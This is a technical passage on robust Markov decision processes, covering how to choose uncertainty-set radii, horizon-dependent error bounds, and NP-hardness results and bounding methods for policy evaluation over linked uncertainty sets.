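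Data from deployment can reveal some of these mistakes. Schnitzer and colleagues guarantee that the robust value is below the true value with a chosen probability, assuming the expressions in the model are correct. If the model requires $\kappa$ to be positive and live trades put the probability of a rise after a purchase between 0.15 and 0.22, no permitted $\kappa$ fits, and the empty parameter region shows that the model is wrong. With an elliptic set whose foci were picked by hand, such a mistake goes unnoticed unless someone compares the set with the prices that follow real orders.

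## Choosing the size of the set

The radius has to cover both the sampling error in the nominal kernel and any real difference between the training and deployment environments. More data reduces only the sampling error, and statistical theory can bound only that part. If the sampling error in one row is at most $\psi$ in the $\ell_1$ norm, and the two environments differ there by at most $b$, then a ball of radius $\psi+b$ around the nominal row contains the deployed row.

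### The coverage guarantee

Suppose a set built from data contains the true kernel $P^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, the minimum over the set can't exceed the value under $P^*$, because $P^*$ is one of the kernels the adversary may pick. Therefore

$$\Pr\Bigl[\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\le R(\pi,P^*)\ \text{for every policy }\pi\Bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The statement covers all policies at once, so it holds even for a policy that the builder chose after seeing the data. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, prove it for $\ell_1$ balls. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves the same for models whose state consists of several variables with separate transition probabilities. The probability is "at least" $1-\delta$ because the bound can hold even if the set misses $P^*$, provided some kernel in the set is worse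 for the policy than $P^*$.

The $\ell_1$ radius for one state-action pair follows from a short argument. The $\ell_1$ distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of next states. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true probability exceeds the observed frequency by $\psi/2$ or more to $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$, where $n$ is the number of observed transitions. With $S$ next states there are $2^S$ groups, but the empty group and the group of all next states can't be wrong. Adding up the chances for the rest and setting the total to $\delta$ gives

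$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}}.$$

For five next states, 1,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the radius is $\sqrt{0.002\ln 600}$, or about 0.113. The adversary may then move just under 6 per cent of the probability. Petrik and Russell's formula counts all $2^S$ groups of next states and gives 0.114.

To cover every state-action pair at once, the builder divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With five states and two actions, each of the ten pairs gets an error probability of 0.5 per cent, and the radius rises to 0.132.

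| Next states | Pairs covered | Samples per pair | $\ell_1$ radius at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.163 |
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1.32 |

Covering more pairs increases the radius only slightly, because their number enters through a logarithm. The number of next states and the number of samples matter much more. Halving the radius takes four times the data. The last row shows the usual problem in practice, since records rarely contain 1,000 examples of every action in every state. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart, so a radius of 1.32 rules out very little. Schnitzer and colleagues divide the error probability even further, among all the individual transition probabilities. They pool the samples for transitions that have the same formula in their model, which narrows the interval and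 leaves fewer intervals to cover.

Petrik and Russell argue that confidence regions are larger than necessary because they protect against every possible value function, when they need to protect only against the one that results from solving the robust problem. In the three-price example, 1,000 samples give an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.098, which lowers the expectation of the values 8, 10 and 12 by 0.196. Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error in their average at 0.155 if the values were fixed in advance. With 100 next states over the same range of values, the ball's penalty would be 0.76 and the Hoeffding bound would still be 0.155. But the values depend on the set, so they can't be fixed in advance. Petrik and Russell's algorithm starts with one guess at the value function, builds a set that is safe for it, and solves the robust problem. If the set isn't safe for the resulting value function,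 the algorithm adds that function to its list and repeats the process until the set is safe for the value function it produces. The method needs a Bayesian model of the transition probabilities, and its guarantee depends on that model.

### When the data did not react

The confidence radius is based on the assumption that every recorded next state came from the true kernel for that state and action. Any policy can be used to collect the data. A replay of historical prices violates the assumption because the recorded prices did not react to the agent's orders.

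Suppose a purchase really moves 0.1 of probability from a fall to a rise, an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.2. With 100 replayed samples, the confidence radius is 0.309, and the set probably contains the true row by luck. With 1,000 samples, the radius is 0.098, and the set almost certainly misses it. The guaranteed expectation for the buyer with values of 12, 10 and 8 would then be about 9.80, rising to about 9.94 with 10,000 samples. Both guarantees are too high, because the true expectation is 9.6, and the additional data increases the error.

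Missing data do less damage than a replay. Chenreddy and Delage describe a machine that its operator can replace before it fails. A cautious operator always replaces it early, so even a very long record contains almost no data on worn machines. The count for those states stays low and the radius stays wide, so the bound is uninformative but correct. In a replay, the count is high and the radius shrinks, even though none of the samples contains information about the effect of the purchase.

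### Evidence for the rest of the radius

Much of the theory leaves the bound $b$ to the user. Chen and colleagues' statistical theory uses a "prescribed uncertainty set". In *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Xu (2025) assume that an agent with data only from the training environment "holds the belief" that deployment will be similar. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the bound can come from either confidence intervals or domain knowledge.

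A small trial deployment gives the best evidence for choosing the radius, where the builder can run one. In the three-price example, a set centred on 1,000 replayed samples needs a radius of about 0.298 to cover both the sampling error and the impact. A set centred on the frequencies from about 110 live orders has a confidence radius of the same size, without any assumption about the impact. With 200 live orders, the radius is 0.219. The orders must be far enough apart not to affect one another, and the trial measures only the impact of orders of the size it uses.

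*Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines a few samples from deployment with expert bounds on how far the deployment kernel lies from the training kernel. For each state-action pair, the method finds the distribution within those bounds that makes the samples most likely, then centres the uncertainty set on it, so a smaller radius suffices. On CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, this did much better than a set centred on the training kernel and enlarged until it covered the deployment kernel. The comparison is biased in the method's favour, because Awad and colleagues computed the expert bounds from the true deployment kernel. A real expert would have to guess them, and a bound that is too tight would exclude the true kernel no matter how many samples were collected.

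Physical limits can provide such bounds. If a change of 0.1 in a friction coefficient moves at most 2 per cent of the probability, and the coefficient can be off by 0.3, the total variation distance is at most 0.06. A response model can give a separate $b$ for each action and order size. Sometimes it is better to put the radius on the model's parameters than on the kernel. Liu and Xu assume that the kernel is a mixture of known distributions with unknown weights. In their three-state example, a radius of 1/8 on the weights allows only a short line of kernels. The smallest total variation ball that covers this line has a radius of 0.1 and contains many kernels that no choice of weights could produce.

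If none of this is available, the builder can train at several radii and compare the policies. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) did this for investment portfolios, scaling a data-based radius up and down and averaging 100 simulations at each setting. The shortfall against an ideal investor was fairly stable at moderate radii and grew when the radius was too large. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which concerns single decisions, selects the radius by how often the cost stayed within the calculated worst case. If no candidate reaches the target, the procedure doubles the largest radius until one does. Without this step, the largest candidate could shrink as the sample grows, leaving no radius large enough to cover a permanent error in the model. Any such comparison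 depends on the test environment. For example, a test on replayed prices, where market impact costs nothing, will favour a radius that leaves no room for impact.

### How the horizon magnifies a radius

The radius applies to every step, so its effect depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let two kernels differ by at most $\tau$ in total variation in every row. Misplacing $\tau$ of the probability once costs at most $\gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)$, because no two states can differ in value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The same mistake can happen at every later step, which multiplies the cost by another $1/(1-\gamma)$. The standard bound on the value a fixed policy can lose, known as the simulation lemma, is therefore

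$$\frac{\gamma\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this keeps adding new errors after the two processes have nothing left in common. They track the probability that the processes still share, which falls by a factor of at most $1-\tau$ per step, and obtain

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\tau)}.$$

| $\gamma$ | Highest possible value | Standard bound for $\tau=0.01$ | Lobel and Parr's bound |
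|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At $\gamma=0.99$, a shift of 1 per cent per step can thus halve the value, whereas the standard bound allows for the loss of nearly all of it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that the standard bound's dependence on the horizon is tight, but Lobel and Parr's result supports this only for very small shifts.

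No smaller bound holds in general. Lobel and Parr construct a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step under the nominal kernel, while the shifted kernel sends 1 per cent of the probability at each step to a state with no reward and no exit. The loss is much smaller if the process recovers. In the three-state example of the good and bad states, an agent that always takes the first action loses 0.047 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.50 at $\gamma=0.99$ if $p$ falls by 0.01. Its maximum return, with $p=1$, is 4.74 and 49.7 respectively, so it loses 1 per cent of the maximum in both cases, because every round starts afresh. A builder should therefore look for states from which the process cannot recover before choosing a radius, and should exclude impossible transitions into them from the set.

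The largest $\tau$ that keeps the worst loss within a tenth of the highest possible value is about 0.012 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.0011 at $\gamma=0.99$. For one state-action pair with five possible next states, confidence radii that small require about 21,000 and 2.5 million samples, respectively. Step length matters for the same reason. If an agent switches from hourly to one-minute decisions, the adversary gets 60 moves where it had one, so keeping the old radius makes the set far more pessimistic.

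### Calibrating the radius and raising it during training

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, fit the radius to held-out data. Their robots use a learned model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how these will change. For each held-out trajectory, Seo and Bajcsy record the largest KL divergence between the model's prediction and what the next image showed. In their simulated car experiments, they set the radius so that 99 per cent of these maxima should fall below it. This is a form of conformal prediction, which assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed but requires new trajectories to resemble the held-out ones. A second constraint keeps the adversary away from states unlike any in the training data.

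One test of the radius of the uncertainty set used a car that had to avoid an obstacle while a disturbance either reversed its steering or pushed it off course. Because the true dynamics were known, it was possible to calculate which states were actually unsafe.

| KL radius | Steering: unsafe states missed | Steering: false alarms | Pushes: unsafe states missed | Pushes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
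| Half the calibrated value | 13.6% | 1.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated value | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated value | 2.2% | 12.6% | 0.7% | 73.3% |

Doubling or halving the size of the set spoiled the result. The calibrated method, used as a safety filter on a real robot arm serving a fried egg, cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves, for single decisions, that the coverage guarantee holds with a radius learned from data if the resulting ball contains the true distribution with the required probability. Conformal calibration alone doesn't ensure this because, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains, it controls a quantile of the outcomes, and the true distribution may lie outside the ball.

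Training at the full radius from the start can also fail, because the agent faces the strongest adversary before it has learned anything. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) start with a small KL radius and raise it towards a chosen final value. Their algorithm estimates how much robust value the agent would lose if the radius grew slightly, and slows the increase when that loss is high. They report average returns 24.1 per cent higher than with ordinary training and fixed or simpler schedules. The table shows average returns for simulated walking robots whose physical parameters varied randomly by up to 10 or 50 per cent.

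| Robot and variation | Ordinary training | Large fixed radius | Gradually raised radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Walker2d, 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Hopper, 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Hopper, 50% | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah, 50% | 386 | 478 | 935 |

The large fixed radius did worse than no robustness on two of the three robots, even under the wide variation it should have helped with. The gradual increase may not explain all of the gain. The update rule balances moving towards the final radius against the performance lost to robustness, so the radius can settle below the final value wherever that loss stays high. Some of the gain may therefore come from training at a smaller radius. The user still has to choose the final value.

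### Signs of a wrong radius

An oversized set often leads to inaction. In another simulation by Seo and Bajcsy, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another. When they removed the constraint against unfamiliar states, which let the adversary produce impossible accidents, one of the control policies never completed the task. It failed outright in 11 per cent of runs and ran out of time in the rest. With the constraint, the same policy succeeded in 63 per cent of runs and failed in 24 per cent, so comparing failure rates alone would favour the version that never completed the task.

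Another symptom of a set that is too large is that values differ little between states. As the radius grows, the adversary can send the agent to the worst states from anywhere, whatever the agent does. At an $\ell_1$ radius of 2, every action leads to the lowest-valued state, and actions differ only in their immediate reward. But if the norm ball has the same radius everywhere, the policy doesn't change with the radius as long as the simplex constraints have no effect. The builder then can't tell that the set is too large, or tune the radius, by watching what the agent does.

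If the radius is too small, the robust policy and its value barely differ from the ordinary ones, and returns fall sharply under mild shifts. Satheesh and colleagues saw this on Hopper, where policies trained with small radii performed poorly under noise. Every policy's return falls as the disturbance grows, so it is more useful to compare policies trained at different radii under the same disturbance.

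The clearest evidence comes from live trials. If the average discounted return stays below the robust value over many episodes, either the set excludes the deployed kernel or the algorithm has miscalculated the minimum. Returns above the robust value are weaker evidence, because the trial period may not have included the conditions the set was meant to cover.

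## Why evaluation becomes intractable when states share uncertain parameters

With a rectangular set, the adversary can deal with each state separately, which makes the worst case easy to compute. But many real uncertainties are shared across states. A market's liquidity on a given afternoon affects every order a trader places, just as one friction coefficient affects every position of a robot's arm. Thin liquidity makes it expensive to sell at once, but it widens the margin a trader earns by posting offers and waiting. A policy that sells at once in some states and waits in others is therefore partly protected. A rectangular set ignores this protection because it lets the adversary choose a different liquidity in each state.

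Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) argue in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that transition probabilities depend on common underlying factors in many applications. Statistics provides another reason to link the rows of the transition kernel. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that the smallest confidence sets for a kernel estimated from plenty of data are ellipsoids. An ellipsoid limits the combined error across all rows, so a large error in one row leaves less room for errors in the others.

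Linking the rows makes the adversary's problem much harder. The agent's problem, finding the best policy for a known kernel, is easy, even though the return depends on the policy for a fixed kernel in much the same way as it depends on the kernel for a fixed policy. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to the agent being able to combine any action in one state with any action in another, while a linked set makes the adversary's options in one state depend on its choices elsewhere.

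Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that robust policy evaluation is NP-hard for uncertainty sets in which linear inequalities may link the rows of different states. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Most computer scientists think this is impossible. The theorem shows that it is hard to decide whether the worst-case value of a fixed policy passes a given threshold, even if all the numbers in the problem are small. The proof, as *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, is a reduction from integer feasibility, the question of whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution in whole numbers. The reduction translates every instance of integer feasibility into an instance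 of robust policy evaluation, so an algorithm that solves the second problem also solves the first.

### A round trip through every node

Grand-Clément gives a different reduction, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of $n$ nodes joined by one-way edges has a round trip that follows the edges and visits every node exactly once. This problem is NP-hard.

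Each node becomes a state. There is only one action, so the agent has nothing to decide. The agent earns 1 whenever the process is at the start node, including at time zero, and nothing elsewhere. The adversary may choose any kernel that uses only the network's edges and is doubly stochastic, meaning that the probabilities entering each node sum to one, as the probabilities leaving it always do. The condition on entering probabilities links the kernel's rows. To minimise the return, the adversary must delay visits to the start node.

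Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the process first returns. After each return it starts afresh, so

$$R=1+\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]+\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]}.$$

Under a doubly stochastic kernel, the process spends the same share of its time at every node it can reach. If it can reach $m$ nodes, the average return time is $m$, which is at most $n$. Since $\gamma^x$ is a convex function of $x$, its average is at least its value at the average, and therefore

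$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]\ge\gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}\ge\gamma^{n},\qquad R\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}.$$

(Grand-Clément's proof multiplies a single random return time by the number of returns instead of adding up separate ones, but the bound is the same.)

If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can put probability 1 on each edge of that cycle. The process then always comes back to its starting state after exactly $n$ steps, and the return equals the bound.

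The converse is harder to prove because the adversary may randomise. Suppose some kernel attains the bound. Then both inequalities above must be equalities, which requires $\tau$ to equal $n$ every time. By Birkhoff's theorem, every doubly stochastic kernel is a weighted average of permutations, each of which sends every node to a single successor and so splits the network into separate cycles. If a permutation in this average had a cycle of fewer than $n$ nodes through the start, the process would follow that cycle with positive probability and return in fewer than $n$ steps. The cycle through the start must therefore be Hamiltonian, meaning it contains all $n$ nodes. The worst-case return equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when such a cycle exists.

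For example, in a graph with four nodes, the edges A→B, B→C, C→D and D→A form a full cycle, and B→A and D→C are shortcuts. The process starts at A, and $\gamma=0.5$. If $q$ is the probability of going from B to C, the condition on entering probabilities forces the probability of going from D to A to be $q$ as well.

| $q$ | Movement | Average return time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | back and forth between A and B | 2 | 1.333 |
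| 0.5 | random | 4 | 1.167 |
| 1 | full cycle | 4 | 1.067 |

With $q=0.5$, the average return time is the same as for the full cycle, but half of the returns happen after two steps, and discounting gives these early returns more weight. The worst case is the full cycle, which gives $1/(1-0.5^4) \approx 1.067$.

If we delete the edge D→A, the only way into A is from B, so the probability of going from B to A must be 1. The worst-case return then rises to 1.333. We can therefore tell whether the network has a full cycle by comparing the worst-case return with 1.067.

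If the set were rectangular, the adversary could choose each row separately. It would send the process from B to C and then back and forth between C and D forever, so the return would be 1 with or without the edge D→A. Suilen and Pérez (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that exact evaluation takes polynomial time if linear inequalities define the set and no inequality involves more than one row.

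### One distribution shared by all states

Another reduction by Grand-Clément, which he credits ChatGPT with finding, shows that a very simple link between states is enough to make evaluation intractable. All states share one distribution $p$ over next states, and the adversary may choose any $p$ over the nodes of a network. The reduction uses the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network contains a clique of a given size, where a clique is a group of nodes in which an edge joins every pair.

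The process begins in a separate start state and then jumps from node to node, drawing each new node from $p$ wherever it is. A jump between two nodes pays nothing if an edge joins them and 1 if not, so drawing the same node twice in a row also pays 1. The first jump, out of the start state, pays nothing. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=1/2$, the discount weights of the later jumps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They sum to one, so the return is the expected payment for a single jump:

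$$R=1-\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j.$$

If the adversary spreads $p$ evenly over a clique of $k$ nodes, the agent earns something only when the same node comes up twice in a row, which has probability $1/k$. Motzkin and Straus proved that the adversary can't do better than spreading $p$ evenly over the largest clique. To see why, suppose $p$ gives positive probability to two nodes that no edge joins. The formula contains no product of these two probabilities, so shifting probability between the nodes changes the return at a constant rate, and in at least one direction the return doesn't increase. The adversary can shift in that direction until one node has no probability left, then repeat this until the remaining nodes form a clique. On a clique the return is $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is smallest when the probabilities are equal.

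In a triangle, the return is 1 if the adversary puts all of $p$ on one node, 1/2 if it splits $p$ evenly over two and 1/3 if it splits $p$ evenly over all three, so the worst-case value is 1/3. A fourth node joined to only one corner doesn't help the adversary, since spreading $p$ evenly over all four nodes gives 1/2, which is higher than 1/3. In general, the worst-case value is at most $1/k$ exactly when the network has a clique of $k$ nodes.

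### Factor sets and rewards that depend on the next state

The clique result limits an earlier positive one. Goyal and Grand-Clement wanted a set that links states but remains easy to compute with. In their model, which underlies the r-rectangular sets described earlier, each row has the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s'),$$

where the weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known and the factors $w_i$ are uncertain. In a market, the factors might be the price distributions in calm and in nervous trading, with weights that depend on the time of day. This form alone rules nothing out, because any set of kernels fits it with one factor per state-action pair. But if the adversary chooses each factor separately, as r-rectangularity requires, both evaluation and the search for a best policy are tractable, as Goyal and Grand-Clement prove.

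The uncertainty set in the clique reduction is r-rectangular with a single factor, yet evaluation is NP-hard. This is compatible with Goyal and Grand-Clément's result because their rewards depend only on the current state and action, while the clique rewards also depend on the next state. In notes from 2026, Grand-Clément states this condition explicitly and adds that evaluation over r-rectangular sets is hard in general without it.

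When rewards don't depend on the next state, we can make the problem rectangular by adding a state for each factor. From state $s$ with action $a$, the process first moves to factor state $i$ with known probability $u_{sa}(i)$, then to the next state according to $w_i$. Only the factor states have uncertain rows, and the adversary chooses each row separately. Each original step becomes two steps, so the discount factor becomes $\sqrt{\gamma}$. In the clique network, if each node gave a fixed reward per visit, the adversary would always send the process to the node with the lowest reward.

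The condition is easy to overlook because it loses no generality in an ordinary MDP, where one can replace a reward that depends on the next state with its expected value, $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s')$. In the robust problem, this expectation depends on the transition probabilities the adversary chooses, so the reward also becomes uncertain and varies with them.

Another standard trick is to record each jump in the state and give the reward one step later. In the clique problem, the state would then be the last two nodes. The rows for different current nodes would lead to different pairs, so they would need separate factors, but all these factors would have to use the same $p$. The adversary could no longer choose them independently, so the new set would not be r-rectangular.

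The condition excludes many trading problems, because a trading agent's reward is often the change in the value of its holdings over a step, which depends on the next price. A builder who uses a factor set for such an agent can't rely on Goyal and Grand-Clement's algorithm to find the worst case.

### Memory, starting states and values

Linked sets also change the form of an optimal policy. The three-state example in the first section showed that memory can help against a set of two kernels. Adding all the mixtures of the kernels removes that advantage for a rectangular set, but may not remove it for a linked set. Grand-Clément shows this with two states and one unknown number $p$, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. From either state, the process goes to the first state with probability $p$ and to the second otherwise. One action gives a reward of 0 if the process stays where it is and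 −1 if it moves. The other gives −1 if it stays and +1 if it moves.

The best stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) takes the first action two thirds of the time. It loses 1/3 per step on average for any $p$, for a total of −3.33 with $\gamma=0.9$. A policy with memory can act the same way for two steps and record which state the first step led to. From then on it assumes that $p$ makes that state more likely, so it takes the first action there and the second action in the other state. This policy guarantees −2.66. The adversary can make the observation uninformative by choosing $p=0.5$, but then the agent loses only 1/4 per step after the first two.

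A real trader can use a shared uncertainty in the same way, because an expensive order in the morning is evidence of a thin market in the afternoon. But the best such policy is hard to represent. Grand-Clément points out that a policy can come as close to the optimum as desired if it uses memory for a limited number of steps and is stationary afterwards. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and a permitted loss of 0.1, this argument requires 44 steps with memory. Even with two states and two actions, the decision at the last of those steps may depend on which of more than $10^{25}$ histories occurred.

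There may also be no single policy that is optimal from every start, fixed or random, as the earlier one-step example with the safe and risky actions showed. Memory partly solves this problem because the agent can remember its starting state and follow the best plan for it. The resulting policy is optimal from any fixed starting state, but may not be when the starting state is random, as in that example.

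For rectangular sets, the robust Bellman operator computes the worst-case value of each state. For linked sets, that value may not be well defined, because several kernels can give the same lowest return from the start but different values elsewhere. In another of Grand-Clément's examples with $\gamma=0.9$, every permitted kernel gives a return of 4.5, but the value of a state that the process never reaches ranges from −4.5 to 4.5. An algorithm can minimize the value of every state at once with a rectangular set, but a linked set may have no single kernel that attains all the minima, as the vendor's two stops showed.

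### How far the hardness results reach

NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances of a problem, and both reductions need many unknown probabilities, whose number grows with the network. The difficulty comes from the number of shared parameters, so evaluation remains tractable when many states share only one, such as a friction coefficient. The builder can evaluate the policy at 1,000 values of the coefficient and take the lowest result, which will be close to the worst case if the kernel changes smoothly. Ten unknown coefficients would need $10^{30}$ evaluations at the same resolution.

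The Hamiltonian reduction also depends on distinguishing returns that are almost equal. With 50 nodes and $\gamma=0.5$, a cycle through all the nodes gives a return of about $1+9\times10^{-16}$, and a cycle through 49 of them gives about $1+1.8\times10^{-15}$. Three decimals would be enough for a trader.

Li and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no method can evaluate policies over general linked sets to within an error $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the problem size and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A method with that running time would need only modest extra work for each further decimal place of accuracy, as robust value iteration does. Li and colleagues conclude that the best realistic hope is a running time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

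The clique reduction further limits approximation. In a network of $n$ nodes, worst-case values of $1/k$ and $1/(k-1)$ differ by at least $1/n^2$, so an error of $1/(3n^2)$ is small enough to tell them apart. A method whose running time was polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, would therefore solve the clique problem quickly. For a fixed error, the running time can be polynomial in the size of the problem, but then it has to rise steeply as the error shrinks. For example, a method can find the worst-case value in a 100-node clique problem to within 0.1 by checking all groups of up to five nodes, including about 75 million groups of five. If a clique of five exists, the value lies between 0 and 0.2, so 0.1 is close enough; otherwise the search finds the exact value. For an error of 0.01, the same method has to check groups of up to fifty nodes,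 and there are about $10^{29}$ groups of fifty.

Finding a good policy can be hard even when evaluation is easy. If the uncertainty set is a short list of kernels, evaluating a policy only requires computing its return under each one. Yet Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding a nearly optimal policy for a finite set is NP-hard. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, this holds for any permitted error below $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this threshold is about 3.6, while the total discounted cost can't exceed 10. Earlier hardness proofs did not settle this because Wiesemann and colleagues' theorem concerns evaluation, Bagnell and colleagues' concerns the search for the best deterministic policy, and Ou and Bi's concerns exactly optimal policies for finite sets.

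The new result also overturned the claim, made in several papers including one by Kitamura and coauthors, that subgradient methods reach a nearly optimal policy for any compact set. These methods improve a policy in small steps using its current worst kernels. Kitamura and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, two actions and two kernels. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has one of 0.505. But every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so a method that starts there and takes small steps gets stuck. An engineer who sees the worst-case cost level off during training on a linked set therefore can't conclude that the policy is close to optimal.

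The easy computations for rectangular sets depend on having the plain worst-case return as the objective. Kitamura and colleagues also consider agents that must keep several costs, such as energy use and wear, below set limits under the worst kernel for each. Deciding whether any policy satisfies all the limits is NP-hard, even if the transitions are sa-rectangular. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and that of the best policy for the true kernel. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the largest regret is also NP-hard for sa-rectangular sets.

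Evaluation is hard for general uncertainty sets, but that doesn't make it hard for every special shape. The Hamiltonian reduction uses inequalities that can encode any network, whereas a norm ball is defined by only a centre and a radius. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the general hardness theorem does not apply to linked sets bounded by a single norm, and proposes an efficient evaluation method for them. For other shapes, it is possible to compute a bound on the worst case instead of its exact value.

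## Bounds and approximations for linked uncertainties

A builder rarely needs the exact worst case. If a firm will deploy a policy only when it guarantees at least 900, the firm only needs to know whether the robust value reaches 900, and two easier calculations often determine this.

### Bracketing the robust value

For a fixed policy and a linked set, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run robust policy evaluation as if the set were rectangular, minimising separately in each state. The result $L$ is the robust value over the rectangular hull, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the true one. The adversary has more options there, so $L$ can't exceed the true robust value.
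2. Check whether the kernel that attains $L$ belongs to the true set. If it does, $L$ is exact, as when both of the vendor's stops sell tea.
3. Otherwise, evaluate the policy under kernels from the true set. Each gives a return at least as high as the robust value. Call the lowest one $U$.
4. Stop if $L$ is high enough to accept the policy or $U$ is low enough to reject it. If neither holds, narrow the gap.

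Splitting the set narrows the gap between the bounds by raising the lower bound $L$. In the four-node network of the previous section, one number $q$ determines both the chance of going from B to C and the chance of going from D to A. The hull lets the adversary set these chances separately, which gives $L=1$, while trying $q=1$ gives the upper bound $U=1.067$. To split the set, we cut the range of $q$ in half and take the hull of each piece.

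| Range of $q$ | Lower bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.000 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.143 | discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.037 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.098 | discard |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.053 | split or stop |

A piece whose lower bound exceeds $U$ can't contain the worst kernel. After two splits, the robust value must lie between 1.053 and 1.067. With ten parameters, halving every range once gives 1,024 pieces, so splitting is practical only when few parameters are shared.

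A similar bracket helps decide whether to look for a better policy. The optimal value of the ordinary MDP for any single kernel in the set is an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee, with or without memory. The vendor's certain route guarantees 0.9, and the best route at $p=0.5$ earns 1, so no other policy can raise the guarantee by more than 0.1.

### Sets made up of rectangular ones

Some linked sets are unions of rectangular sets, which makes them much easier to work with. One example is the set $\|P-P_0\|_p\le\beta$, where a single norm limits the combined error in all rows. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) writes this set as the union of all sa-rectangular balls whose radii $b_{sa}$ satisfy $\|b\|_p\le\beta$. The adversary can therefore divide the budget $\beta$ among the rows and then solve an easy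 rectangular problem.

Suppose a trader makes 100 separate trades a day, each with the three-price row and payoffs of 8, 10 and 12, for an expected total of 1,000. An $\ell_2$ radius of $b$ lowers the expected payoff of one trade by $2.83b$. If the trades share a budget of 0.2, the adversary does the most damage by giving each trade 0.02, and the total falls by 5.7. The hull allows the full 0.2 on every trade, so the total falls by 57. Kumar and colleagues object to the hull because its volume exceeds the ball's by a factor exponential in the number of states. The trader's loss is a better measure, and the hull multiplies it only by the square root of the number of trades, though that is still a factor of ten here.

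For small radii, the worst kernel has the form $P_0-bk^{\top}$. Every row moves along the same direction $k$, by an amount proportional to its share of the budget. Kumar and colleagues use this to express the robust value through quantities of the nominal environment alone:

$$\min_P R(\pi,P)=R(\pi,P_0)-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{(k\cdot v)\,(d\cdot b^{\pi})}{1+\gamma\,k\cdot v_b}.$$

Here $v$ is the policy's nominal value function, $d$ counts the policy's discounted visits to each state, $b^{\pi}$ is the radius in each state averaged over the policy's actions, and $v_b$ is the value function with those radii as rewards. The adversary gains by putting its budget on rows the agent uses often, because this makes $d\cdot b^{\pi}$ large.

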